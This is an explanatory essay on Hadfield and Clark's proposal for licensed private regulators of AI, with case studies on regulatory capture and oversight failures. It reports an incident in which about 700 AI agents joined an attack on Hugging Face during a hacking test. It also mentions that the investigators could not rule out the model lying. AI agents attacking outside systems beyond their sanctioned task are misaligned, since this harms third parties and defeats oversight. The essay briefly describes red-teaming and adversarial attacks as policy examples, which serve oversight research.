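# Regulatory markets: Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators of AI

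## What Hadfield and Clark propose, and why

In a regulatory market, companies must buy regulation from one of several competing private regulators, which the government licenses and audits. The government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators decide how to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed using such markets to govern artificial intelligence. Their fullest account is *Regulatory Markets* (2026), an article in the law journal Jurimetrics. California's SB 813 of September 2026, under which the state designates expert auditors of AI risk, adopts part of the idea.

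Hadfield and Clark both have ties to the AI industry. When the first version came out, Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield also held a post there. Clark is now at a company that a regulatory market would regulate. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and her June 2026 CV also lists part-time research at Google and an advisory role at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI (Hadfield 2026). These ties are relevant when weighing their claim that private firms would invent better regulation than governments can, though they don't refute it.

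The proposal has gone through three versions. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint dated December 2019, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued mainly that regulators work more slowly than AI laboratories and have far less to spend, using commercial drones as their worked example. In a 2023 preprint, Hadfield and Clark rebuilt the case around two failings of existing AI policy, which they called the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. They also criticized policymakers for treating AI like a hazardous product, when its deeper effect is to disrupt regulation itself. For example, a medical device that keeps learning after approval does not fit an approval procedure meant for devices that stay the same, even if it never hurts anyone.

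The Jurimetrics article keeps the two deficits, updates the survey of laws to 2025 and adds a market for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. It was slow to reach print, as Hadfield (2024) had already listed it as accepted in a CV from April of that year. The mechanism changed little, and whole paragraphs describing it are the same in 2019 and 2026. Hadfield and Clark mainly revised the argument for it and the example. They present it as an addition to existing AI governance tools and do not expect it to suit every case.

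### Rules from a market, under public control

The design comes from chapter 10 of Hadfield's book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017). She starts from the economic argument that people who trade need rules to make their dealings reliable, so a private supplier can sometimes profit by providing those rules. As examples, Clark and Hadfield cite stock exchanges, which regulated securities privately before governments did, and companies such as Nike, Apple and Walmart, which write standards on child labour and workplace safety into their suppliers' contracts and enforce them with fines or by ending the contract.

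Privately made rules serve whoever pays for them, so Hadfield wants the government to oversee the market. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Hadfield calls for a "superregulator" that licenses providers of law and legal services and lets them compete. *Superregulation* explains how this differs from ordinary outcomes-based regulation in a simple way that has a large effect. Ordinarily, the government sets a result, such as a limit on the release of toxins, and each company designs its own way of achieving it. Hadfield gives the design work to private regulators, whom the government approves and then judges by how well they achieve the result.

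### The existing options

Governments already have several ways to regulate, and the main difference between them is who chooses the method. Under prescriptive regulation, also known as command-and-control, the government chooses the method, writes detailed rules and punishes breaches. Hadfield and Clark quote Canada's toy regulations, which specify exactly what a toy maker has to test. A plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

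Performance-based regulation sets the required result and lets the company choose the method. Under management-based regulation, the company also identifies the risks and writes its own plan for managing them. A government or an outside certifier may have to approve the plan, and the government can punish a company that has no plan or ignores it. Under self-regulation, companies or their associations write the rules. Industry standards are drawn up by expert committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies adopt these standards voluntarily, though governments often refer to them in law.

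Hadfield and Clark consider nearly all Western AI policy to be management-based. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk-management process, keep records and provide for human oversight. The voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends much the same. Neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. The exceptions are two EU laws on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Markets Act, for example, bars dominant platforms from ranking their own products above their rivals'. Hadfield and Clark approve of a legislature setting these limits, but take no position on whether the EU chose the right ones.

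### The two deficits

The technical deficit is that governments cannot turn public goals into workable technical requirements for AI fast enough. A law can require an AI system to be fair, but statisticians have many measures of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so an engineer can't tell from the law what to build. Requirements that a system be "explainable" or "robust" have the same problem. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield said that "nobody knows what laws we should pass" and that any law would be out of date immediately.

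Governments can sometimes write concrete requirements for AI quickly, as an example in the Jurimetrics article itself shows. By 2024 a committee of China's national standards administration had turned a general regulation on generative AI into numerical requirements. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark link China's speed to the party-state's direct reach into companies, and they note that nobody yet knows how these limits affect the quality and cost of the systems. It is also unclear whether the tests measure anything useful.

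Western governments mostly hope that standards bodies will supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark call this a false hope, partly because the standards they have seen lack that detail. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI, requires a business to adopt a responsible AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and log how its systems behave, but the business decides what fairness means and how to test for it. In their 2019 paper, Clark and Hadfield also object on economic grounds that standards bodies work by committee and consensus, and compete to have their standard become the single global one. Once one standard has won, the pressure to improve it may disappear.

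A better standard would not satisfy them either, because of the democratic deficit: their term for leaving value choices about AI to companies and industry standards bodies that do not answer to the public. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The documents are not even free to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. (The European Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to standards from European bodies that EU law relies on, which may change this in Europe.)

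Hadfield and Clark think that making standards committees more open would not solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject matter. Standards bodies developed around products such as screw threads, steel rails and telegraph coils, where the public wanted little more than parts that fit. People agreed on the goal even when lives were at stake, as in 1836, when the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. People agree less about what counts as discrimination. A technical report on bias in AI that ISO published in 2021 offers a set of statistical measures, but engineers on a committee have no standing to decide which discrimination is unlawful. Societies decide that through legislation, case law, judges and juries.

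This is a good argument about discrimination. It is weaker for the many AI requirements where everybody agrees on the goal and disagrees only about the engineering. Hadfield and Clark accept this when they say that engineers should probably write the standards that stop an autonomous vehicle from randomly losing control.

### How the market would work

Self-driving cars, one of Hadfield and Clark's recurring examples, show how the mechanism works. The government first sets the outcome it requires, which can be a metric, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Organizations that want to regulate car companies then apply for a licence, and each must show in advance that its regulatory system can deliver the outcome. These organizations may be for-profit or nonprofit, but they must be independent of the companies they regulate.

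The government licenses several private regulators. It also requires every target, Hadfield and Clark's term for a company or other organization that the government wants regulated, to contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. A car company, for example, can choose its regulator and later switch to another, but it must always have one.

From then on the private regulator does the regulating. Its authority rests on the contract and on the government's permission to impose requirements and collect fines. It can use traditional methods such as written rules, inspections and penalties, but Hadfield and Clark also want private regulators to build regulatory technology, meaning tools and methods, often software, that monitor or shape a target's conduct directly. A regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles, use machine learning to identify behaviour that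 raises the risk of accidents, and require a risk assessment from the company. It might also develop ways to modify the cars' algorithms. A regulator of banks might take regular automated samples of transactions and check how the bank's AI systems had performed.

The government oversees the regulators. It tracks accidents and checks whether any regulator's clients have too many. In banking, it could audit random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients to see how much money laundering got through. If a regulator fails these tests, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Hadfield and Clark roughly estimate that a government might oversee five or ten regulators in a field where it would otherwise oversee a thousand companies. It would still need technical experts, and they concede that their scheme may reduce the difficulty of recruiting them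 but will not remove it.

The government may also need to cap the share of targets that any one regulator serves, and it has to keep it easy for targets to switch regulators. Clark and Hadfield suggest that when a target switches, its old regulator should have to give the target's test sets and results to the new one.

### Competition on cost

In a market where companies choose their own regulator, the most lenient one would win the most customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent this. A regulator that fails to achieve the outcome the government has set loses its licence, so regulators should differ in cost and efficiency but not in leniency. In their drone example, the training that makes an AI model harder to fool is expensive and can make the drone worse at its job. A regulator that found a cheaper method with less loss of performance, and could prove to the government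 that it worked, would take business from its rivals.

The proposal depends on the audits. If the government cannot tell good results from bad ones, regulators can compete on leniency and are open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Hadfield and Clark are not quite consistent about the rule, either. In her essay for the American Academy, Hadfield has regulators competing on both cost and quality. In the drone example, Clark and Hadfield imagine regulators publishing the safety improvements they have achieved relative to their competitors, with temporary exclusive access to a share of the market as a possible reward. There is a sensible reason to want regulators to compete on how well they meet public goals. A regulator that competes on cost alone has no motive to do better than the government's minimum, which rises only when the government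 raises it.

### Money and talent

The main reason for having a market is to attract investment. Hadfield and Clark think that overseeing AI will itself require AI, which somebody has to pay to develop. Clark and Hadfield compare the US National Science Foundation's total spending of about $6 billion in 2017 with the $16.5 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on research and development in the same fiscal year. Hadfield and Clark also cite a 2024 calculation from Georgetown University that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety. None of these figures measures spending on regulatory methods, but the companies building AI almost certainly have more money than the bodies overseeing it.

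A legal duty to buy regulation would create paying customers. Investors could then back several regulatory start-ups at once and expect some to fail, which a public agency can rarely do. The start-ups would also attract staff from AI companies, which hold much of the knowledge of how AI systems go wrong. Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to form a start-up that would prove its tools to governments and then sell them to AI companies. They also expected regulated companies to share data more freely with a private regulator, under contract and with protection for intellectual property, than with a government that might misuse it.

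The weakest part of Hadfield and Clark's argument is the claim that governments could not do this work themselves. They write that inventing such technology is "just not what the public sector is good at", and they cite Hadfield's own book to support the claim that governments are not designed to take the necessary risks. Yet the same article describes the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which Britain created in 2023 to research and develop safety tests inside government. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that public bodies can build good tests, but private investors have more money and can try more approaches at once.

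### A market for testing frontier models

The longest example in the Jurimetrics article is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The policy goal is to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to help make biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark chose this field because demand for the service already exists. AI companies red-team their own models, and some bring in outsiders. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to work on this risk in 2023, and nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test models for developers. Hadfield and Clark add that governments and the public will trust the reports only if the testers are independent. Currently, each AI company's management decides which results are good enough.

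The government would open the market in stages. It would first announce when it expected to license independent testing companies, and set a date by which every developer of a frontier model, open- or closed-source, must have a paid contract with one of them. It would then set the licensing criteria. Nobody can specify a threshold for these, because researchers are only beginning to understand how much a model could add to a would-be attacker's abilities.

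Hadfield and Clark therefore start from the principle that a testing company's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to extract this kind of help. The principle covers help that would make non-state actors more able to produce the agents on an official US list than they already are.

The licensing agency would be a group of experts who apply the principle. They would decide what counts as high confidence, as "not vulnerable" and as "state-of-the-art", and keep those judgements under review. They would give early guidance to companies planning to apply, rule on the first applications, and then evaluate the licensees' systems, technology and performance, fairly often at first. The requirements would change as the experts learned more, and Hadfield and Clark expect further qualitative conditions or specific metrics to follow. As for the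 supply of regulators, they predict that today's nonprofit testing groups would either attract large philanthropic grants or become for-profit start-ups.

The outcome is much harder to measure here than it was for cars. A government can count crashes, but it cannot count the attacks that good testing prevented, so the licence depends on expert opinion about methods. The democratic argument also looks different. Few people dispute that AI should not help terrorists, just as few dispute that boilers should not explode. The political question is how much risk to accept and how much of a burden to place on developers and users. In this example, the experts answer that question whenever they decide what "high confidence" means, and Hadfield and Clark give no rule for choosing these experts.

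### The drone prototype and a voluntary start

The 2019 example dealt with a narrower and more measurable danger, adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds an AI model an input crafted to fool it. In a well-known demonstration, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon with near certainty. A drone that steers by such a model could make a mistake with physical consequences. Clark and Hadfield proposed that companies making or using commercial drones be required to hire a licensed regulator to check their models' resistance to attack. The regulator could keep a secret set of attacks to test clients' models, and the government could judge the regulator partly by how often attacks succeeded once the drones were in use. Licences would be narrow at first, perhaps covering one class of model, and a regulator that wanted to grow would have to persuade the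 government to widen its licence.

The government in this example might be a national aviation agency or a single city. For a pilot, Clark and Hadfield leaned towards creating a new body rather than using the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight record they thought poor. Legislation would have to set the outcomes or let the new body set them, authorize that body to license and supervise regulators, and require drone companies to buy the regulators' services. It would probably also have to override other rules on the same subject.

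They offered a second route in case legislators did nothing. Drone makers, software developers and companies planning large fleets could form a consortium that temporarily took the government's place. It would set the criteria and invite organizations to apply for authorization as regulators. Units inside its member companies could also apply, provided they followed rules on independence and confidentiality. Public certificates would give drone companies a reason to take part. The consortium would also commit to a plan for handing oversight to a public agency once the system had proved workable. This route has the advantage that it could begin without a new law. But it also begins with industry choosing the outcomes, which Hadfield and Clark would later call a democratic deficit, and only the consortium's own promise would oblige it to hand over oversight. The 2026 article does not repeat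 the suggestion.

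## Capture and lax oversight

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, companies pay the private regulators that oversee them, so regulatory capture is the most obvious objection. Capture can involve bribery, but Hadfield and Clark also list less blatant forms of influence that already affect public agencies: companies lobby and donate to campaigns, their executives move in the same professional circles as regulators, and regulators depend on industry for information. A regulatory market adds commercial pressure, because a private regulator that displeases its clients can lose them.

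### The race to the bottom

Competition among regulators could steadily weaken regulation, because companies choose and pay their regulator. Companies would prefer a lenient one, since strict regulation costs money and delays products. Regulators would then relax their standards to attract customers, and those that refused would lose business. If the government failed to notice or did nothing, standards would keep falling, while every company could still point to the approval of a licensed regulator.

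Hadfield and Clark build the first step into their design, and they accept that regulators might collaborate with AI companies to "cheat on government goals". Their main defence is the threat of losing a licence. They also expect regulators to watch one another and expose rivals who cheat. Some might, but a regulator that sees a rival winning clients through leniency can also become lenient too. The remaining safeguard is the government's audits, but both failures that Hadfield and Clark discuss are cases in which the government did its part badly.

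### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings. US regulators began to rely on them in the 1930s, for example by barring banks from buying bonds with low grades. According to Clark and Hadfield, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that securities dealers must hold to ratings from agencies it recognized in 1973, and many other financial rules followed.

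In the same decade, the agencies started charging the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. These issuers needed good ratings to sell their bonds to banks and pension funds, so they were buying what the law professor Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license".

This was close to a regulatory market without government oversight. The SEC approved the agencies but did not supervise them, and it shielded them from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. Courts protected them further by treating ratings as opinions covered by the right to free speech. S&P and Moody's gave their top grade to a bond issue from Orange County, California, a few months before the county went bankrupt in 1994. Enron had high ratings right up to its collapse in 2001.

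Congress responded with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which gave the SEC some new powers, including the power to suspend an agency that lacked the resources to produce ratings with integrity. But the Act kept the agencies' exemption from liability, and it forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Two years later the agencies cut whole classes of mortgage-backed securities from AAA to junk almost overnight.

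Clark and Hadfield also cite a 2019 study by Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker, which found that S&P, after damaging its reputation through errors that forced it to withdraw some ratings, recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This is what the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts, though an agency with a reputation for inaccuracy ought to have won its customers back by being more careful. The example involves only one agency, but it is the most direct evidence in either of the two cases that customers who pay for an assessment will reward a favorable one.

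The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to review every recognized rating agency at least once a year. Clark and Hadfield, following Partnoy, thought little had changed by 2017. The office's public reports did not name the agencies that broke the rules. The office could not bring enforcement cases itself, and the SEC brought few. Dodd-Frank also removed the agencies' protection from lawsuits, but the SEC in effect restored it.

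### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could behave in ways the plane's pilots had not learned to handle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the checking of the plane's safety to Boeing's own employees.

Before 2004, the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer. The company paid them, but they reported to the FAA. Under the system that followed, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorizes a unit within the company, and the company picks and manages the unit's staff. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, journalists reported that Boeing managers had discouraged employees from raising problems with the plane's software.

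The US Department of Transportation's inspector general had been warning about the FAA's oversight for years. In 2012 he confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account. His 2015 report found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing workers who did tasks on the agency's behalf, but had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year. Oversight was especially weak in the supply chain, and the FAA checked only 4 per cent of the people doing certification work for it. Inspectors concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors. The FAA's model for deciding how many inspectors each office needed left out its Boeing office.

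Congress tightened the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The people who certify large airliners on the FAA's behalf still work for the manufacturer, but the FAA must now approve each of them, and supervisors who interfere with them can face fines.

### Hadfield and Clark's reply

Hadfield and Clark conclude from both cases that governments failed to invest in oversight. They add that Boeing was regulating itself, whereas their private regulators would be independent. They imagine a manufacturer turning its safety team into a separate start-up, which would work under FAA supervision to guarantee that new planes were safe. Its staff would not take orders from managers who wanted the plane approved quickly. The start-up's fees would also cover part of the cost of regulation, so less of it would depend on government budgets.

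An outside start-up differs from Boeing's own employees, but it would still need Boeing's money, and the rating agencies were independent of the issuers too. The inspector general's findings also concern the FAA as much as Boeing. If the supervising agency's managers side with industry against their own inspectors, moving Boeing's safety staff into a separate company will not help much.

Hadfield and Clark are right that nobody supervised the credit rating agencies properly, but this was partly deliberate. Congress banned the SEC from regulating rating methods five years after Enron had shown what was wrong with them. By then, as Clark and Hadfield point out, so many laws relied on ratings that the agencies had little reason to fear losing their approved status. Lax oversight can be part of the same race to the bottom, since companies that profit from it will lobby to keep it.

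Hadfield and Clark concede that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will". Their best defence is that a government too weak to supervise private regulators would probably also do badly at regulating AI companies directly. The Boeing case weakens their hope that supervision would be easier with fewer organizations to watch, because the FAA had an office dedicated to Boeing alone and still failed.

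Neither failure tests the full design, because the rating agencies were independent but had almost no supervision, and Boeing's certifiers were not independent. The two cases show that private regulation fails without competent public oversight, which Hadfield and Clark accept, but they don't show whether it succeeds with it.

### A model of the regulators' incentives

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used evolutionary game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. Players in this kind of model copy others who are doing better, rather than working out the best strategy in advance.

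The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff, which lets it catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, or save the money and catch none. Investing leaves it one unit worse off. Companies race each other to bring a new AI capability to market. Each company's strategy is to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it sees that its regulator has invested.

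In the paper's main example, skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 per cent risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the regulator has not invested, two safe companies can expect about 49 units each, and two unsafe ones about 30. But a company that skips safety work against a safe rival can expect 60, so both skip it and end up worse off. A regulator that has invested slows any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed. This lowers the expected reward for skipping safety work against a safe rival to about 44, so being safe becomes the better choice.

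Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for cases where companies choose to be unsafe but would jointly do better if all were safe. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33 to 78 per cent. Below that range the companies jointly gain from taking the risk, and above it they choose safety without a regulator.

They then compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under bounty incentives, a regulator receives 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. Under vigilant incentives, it receives 1.2 units for every company it oversees, but loses the money if it misses unsafe conduct. The table gives a regulator's expected net payoff in each case.

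| What companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties, regulators that invest lose money even when every company is unsafe. Each catches 60 per cent of its companies and earns 0.72, less than the one unit it spent. A bounty above 1.67 would cover the cost, but only until companies under these regulators began behaving safely. The regulators would then have nobody to catch, so they would stop investing, and the companies would become unsafe again.

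Vigilant incentives pay regulators for deterring unsafe behavior. When companies are safe only under a regulator that has invested, that regulator keeps its payment and gains 0.2 overall, while one that has not invested gets nothing. The payment only has to exceed the cost of investing. This does not fully solve the problem, because if companies become safe out of habit, a regulator can stop investing and still collect 1.2, and standards slip until companies notice.

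To see which strategies win in the long run, Bova and colleagues let players occasionally switch strategy at random. The higher the new strategy's payoff, the more likely others are to copy it. These random switches are so rare that a new strategy either takes over its group or dies out before the next one appears. The market is therefore almost always in one of six states, each pairing one regulator strategy with one company strategy. Bova and colleagues calculate the share of time it spends in each. With bounties, regulators do not invest and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. With vigilant incentives, the market spends much more time in the state where regulators have invested and companies act safely as a result.

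The licence Hadfield and Clark propose works rather like a vigilant incentive, because the regulator keeps its income unless the government finds it failing. Bova and colleagues' model therefore gives some support to this design over bounties, which reward regulators for the number of violations they find. Bova and colleagues add that bounties would tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate violations.

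But the result depends on the oversight that was missing in the two historical cases. In the model, the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator has missed. If it discovered only some of them, a regulator that had not invested would keep part of its income. With a payment of 1.2 units, investing would then be worthwhile only if the government found more than 83 per cent of the misses. If it found half, the payment would have to exceed 2 units. Bova and colleagues find that overly generous payments also do harm, because regulators then keep slowing companies down when the benefits of speed outweigh the risk.

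The model also leaves out the race to the bottom, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, and the incentive comes from the government. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators who will judge them favourably, though they think some might pay extra for a prestigious one. They acknowledge that they have not modelled capture, but suspect it would be harder in a market with many regulators, since even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. This argument is not very convincing when companies choose their own regulator, because a company then needs only one lenient regulator.

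Their comparison with direct government regulation also needs care, because it depends on how the model measures social welfare. A government regulator with the same detection rate made companies safer than the market did, eliminating unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone. The market still came out ahead overall because private regulators stop investing when they can't deter companies, which avoids slowing development that the model counts as worth the risk. But in the basic version, social welfare is just the sum of the companies' own payoffs. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models with a disaster risk of around 50 per cent and a fourfold speed advantage, and conclude that a regulatory market would mainly bring overregulation, a conclusion few members of the public would share. When they add large harms to outsiders, overregulation stops being an important concern, so the market's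 advantage over the government should shrink considerably.

### Who pays for AI evaluation now

Organizations that test AI models already work under some of these pressures, even without a licensing system. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cited a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. According to the group's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (2025), independent assessors should be reasonably disinterested in the result, and nobody should restrict what they examine or how they describe their findings.

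A 2026 inquiry by the testing group METR meets this standard only in part. During a test of hacking skills in July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for running its models. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), an article on SB 813 on the news site The Next Web, mentioned the credits.

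The credits are probably the smaller problem, since they paid for computing rather than salaries and the report was unflattering to OpenAI. But they tied the investigators to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of their analysis, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's work but could not rule them out.

OpenAI's control over access and publication matters more. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem. Six of the questions closely resembled ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, so OpenAI did not simply dictate them. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important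 to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had marked.

METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Wijk and colleagues said that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure to stay on good terms with a company even when it charges no fee.

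A legal duty to hire a regulator would relieve some of this pressure, because an AI company could no longer respond to a harsh report by denying outsiders access. But it could still hire a more lenient regulator next time. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman raised a similar concern about the independence rules published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations. He argued that the rules cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage, and that they overlook evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers.

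The post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how staff move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. The chief executive of one evaluator, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties don't prove that anyone has softened a report, but they raise a concern about Hadfield and Clark's plan, which relies on experts leaving AI companies to staff the new regulators.

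One possible remedy is to put a third party between the company and its evaluator. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) objects that AI safety claims currently rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding. But changing who pays would not be enough. If the clearinghouse paid regulators for each client and companies still chose among them, the most lenient regulator could still attract the most clients and money. Assigning regulators to companies would remove that incentive, but it would also end the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark count on to make regulation cheaper and more inventive.

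## Competition, measurable outcomes and public accountability

Licensing several private regulators does not guarantee that they will compete. The closest real test is in England and Wales, where the Legal Services Act 2007 put several regulators of lawyers under a single supervisor. Clark and Hadfield wrote in 2019 that this scheme had all the features of their proposal.

### Lawyers' regulators in England and Wales

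Solicitors and barristers used to regulate themselves. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, complained that the professions were run largely for their own members' benefit. Parliament eventually responded by creating the Legal Services Board, which approves and supervises regulators but does not regulate lawyers itself. Anyone doing one of six kinds of reserved work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, needs a licence from an approved regulator and pays that regulator's fees. Other legal work, including giving advice and drafting wills, needs no licence.

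By 2019 there were nine approved regulators. Several came out of the old professional bodies, which had to separate regulation from lobbying. For example, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, spun off the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

Competition among legal businesses increased. Clark and Hadfield report that new providers and business models won about a third of the market within three to six years, and that these providers innovated more and had more satisfied customers. But the regulators hardly competed. Each oversees a professional title, such as solicitor, barrister or legal executive, so a lawyer who wanted a different regulator would have to requalify. Firms could switch more easily, but they entered the scheme only in 2012 and had several regulators to choose from only after 2017. With few lawyers or firms to win or lose, the regulators mostly kept their old methods.

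Clark and Hadfield treat this as a design mistake. Nobody set out to create a market, and they think a designer who wanted one could have reduced switching costs fairly easily. They may be right, but even a planned transfer can be slow. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, wants to hand supervision of its members to the SRA. An opinion column in the Law Gazette mocked CILEX for not having finished more than 18 months after it announced the "final stages".

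### The collapse of Axiom Ince

The scheme has since had worse problems than a lack of competition. In October 2023 the SRA closed Axiom Ince, a law firm that had grown quickly by buying others. About £60 million of clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. According to the Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*, the firm's owner had also been its compliance officer for legal practice, finance and anti-money laundering.

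The board hired a law firm from Northern Ireland, which the SRA does not regulate, to investigate. The investigators found that the SRA had not taken all the steps it could or should have, according to the Legal Services Board's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*. In May 2025 the board ordered the SRA to make changes within a year, using this power for the first time. Two more firms, SSB and PM Law, collapsed after Axiom Ince, and PM Law's collapse brought the total loss of client money to about £100 million.

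The Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026) rated 48 of the SRA's 60 promised steps as complete, five as partly complete and seven as still to come. But the consultants could not yet show that the changes worked, for example that they helped the SRA identify risks earlier. The SRA commissioned the audit itself, as the board required, and agreed the grading scale with the consultants.

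In *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers*, the Legal Services Board kept its orders in force and announced more targets. It also described a separate review of PM Law, which found weaknesses like those in the Axiom Ince case. The SRA had known about some of these weaknesses since 2023.

The Legal Services Board (2026) can fine a regulator up to 5 per cent of its regulatory income, take over its functions or, as a last resort, cancel its approval. Cancellation is a weak threat while solicitors have no other regulator to go to. The credit rating agencies were similarly hard to replace. Competition therefore matters for discipline as well as innovation, because a government can revoke a licence only if other regulators can take on the clients.

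The supervisor, the Legal Services Board, also did badly. In the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), the lead reviewer, Richard Lloyd, concluded that the board had "lost its way". Its ratings had reflected some of the Solicitors Regulation Authority's weaknesses but not how serious they were. In the New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026), the president of the Law Society blamed an approach adopted in 2022 that relied on regulators' self-reports. The Law Society has its own interests here, but Lloyd also found that the board was not close enough to the regulators it supervised.

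This is awkward for Hadfield and Clark, who expect a government to find it easier to oversee five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. The board had nine to oversee, and few resources. According to the Ministry of Justice, the board's budget was about £5.7 million in 2025–26, and it budgeted for fewer than 50 staff the following year. The nine regulators are responsible for more than 197,000 lawyers.

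Many of the proposals for reform would reduce the number of regulators. The parliamentary justice committee suggested in November 2026 that a single regulator could simplify the system (Rose, 2026, *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*). The official consumer panel also wants one (Legal Futures, *Consumer panel lays out case for single legal regulator*). The government has promised a comprehensive review but not committed to a single regulator, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, opposes one (Rose, 2026, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*). Nearly twenty years after the Act, England and Wales have the complexity of many regulators with little of the benefit. This doesn't prove that competing regulators fail, because these ones barely competed.

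### Too few AI companies

A more basic difficulty is that only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. Each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Hadfield and Clark accept that a competitive market will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

Their remedies are competition law, caps on each regulator's market share and rules that make it easy for developers to switch regulators. Caps work poorly in a very small market. Suppose six developers must choose among three regulators, and no regulator may serve more than a third of them. Each regulator then has two clients and no room for another, so a developer can switch only by swapping places with another developer. Raising the cap to half would create some room, but a regulator with two clients would still lose half of them if one left, which gives each client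 a lot of influence over it.

Clark and Hadfield suggest requiring a regulator to hand over its test sets when a client leaves. This would make switching easier, but it would also give the regulator less reason to develop good secret tests.

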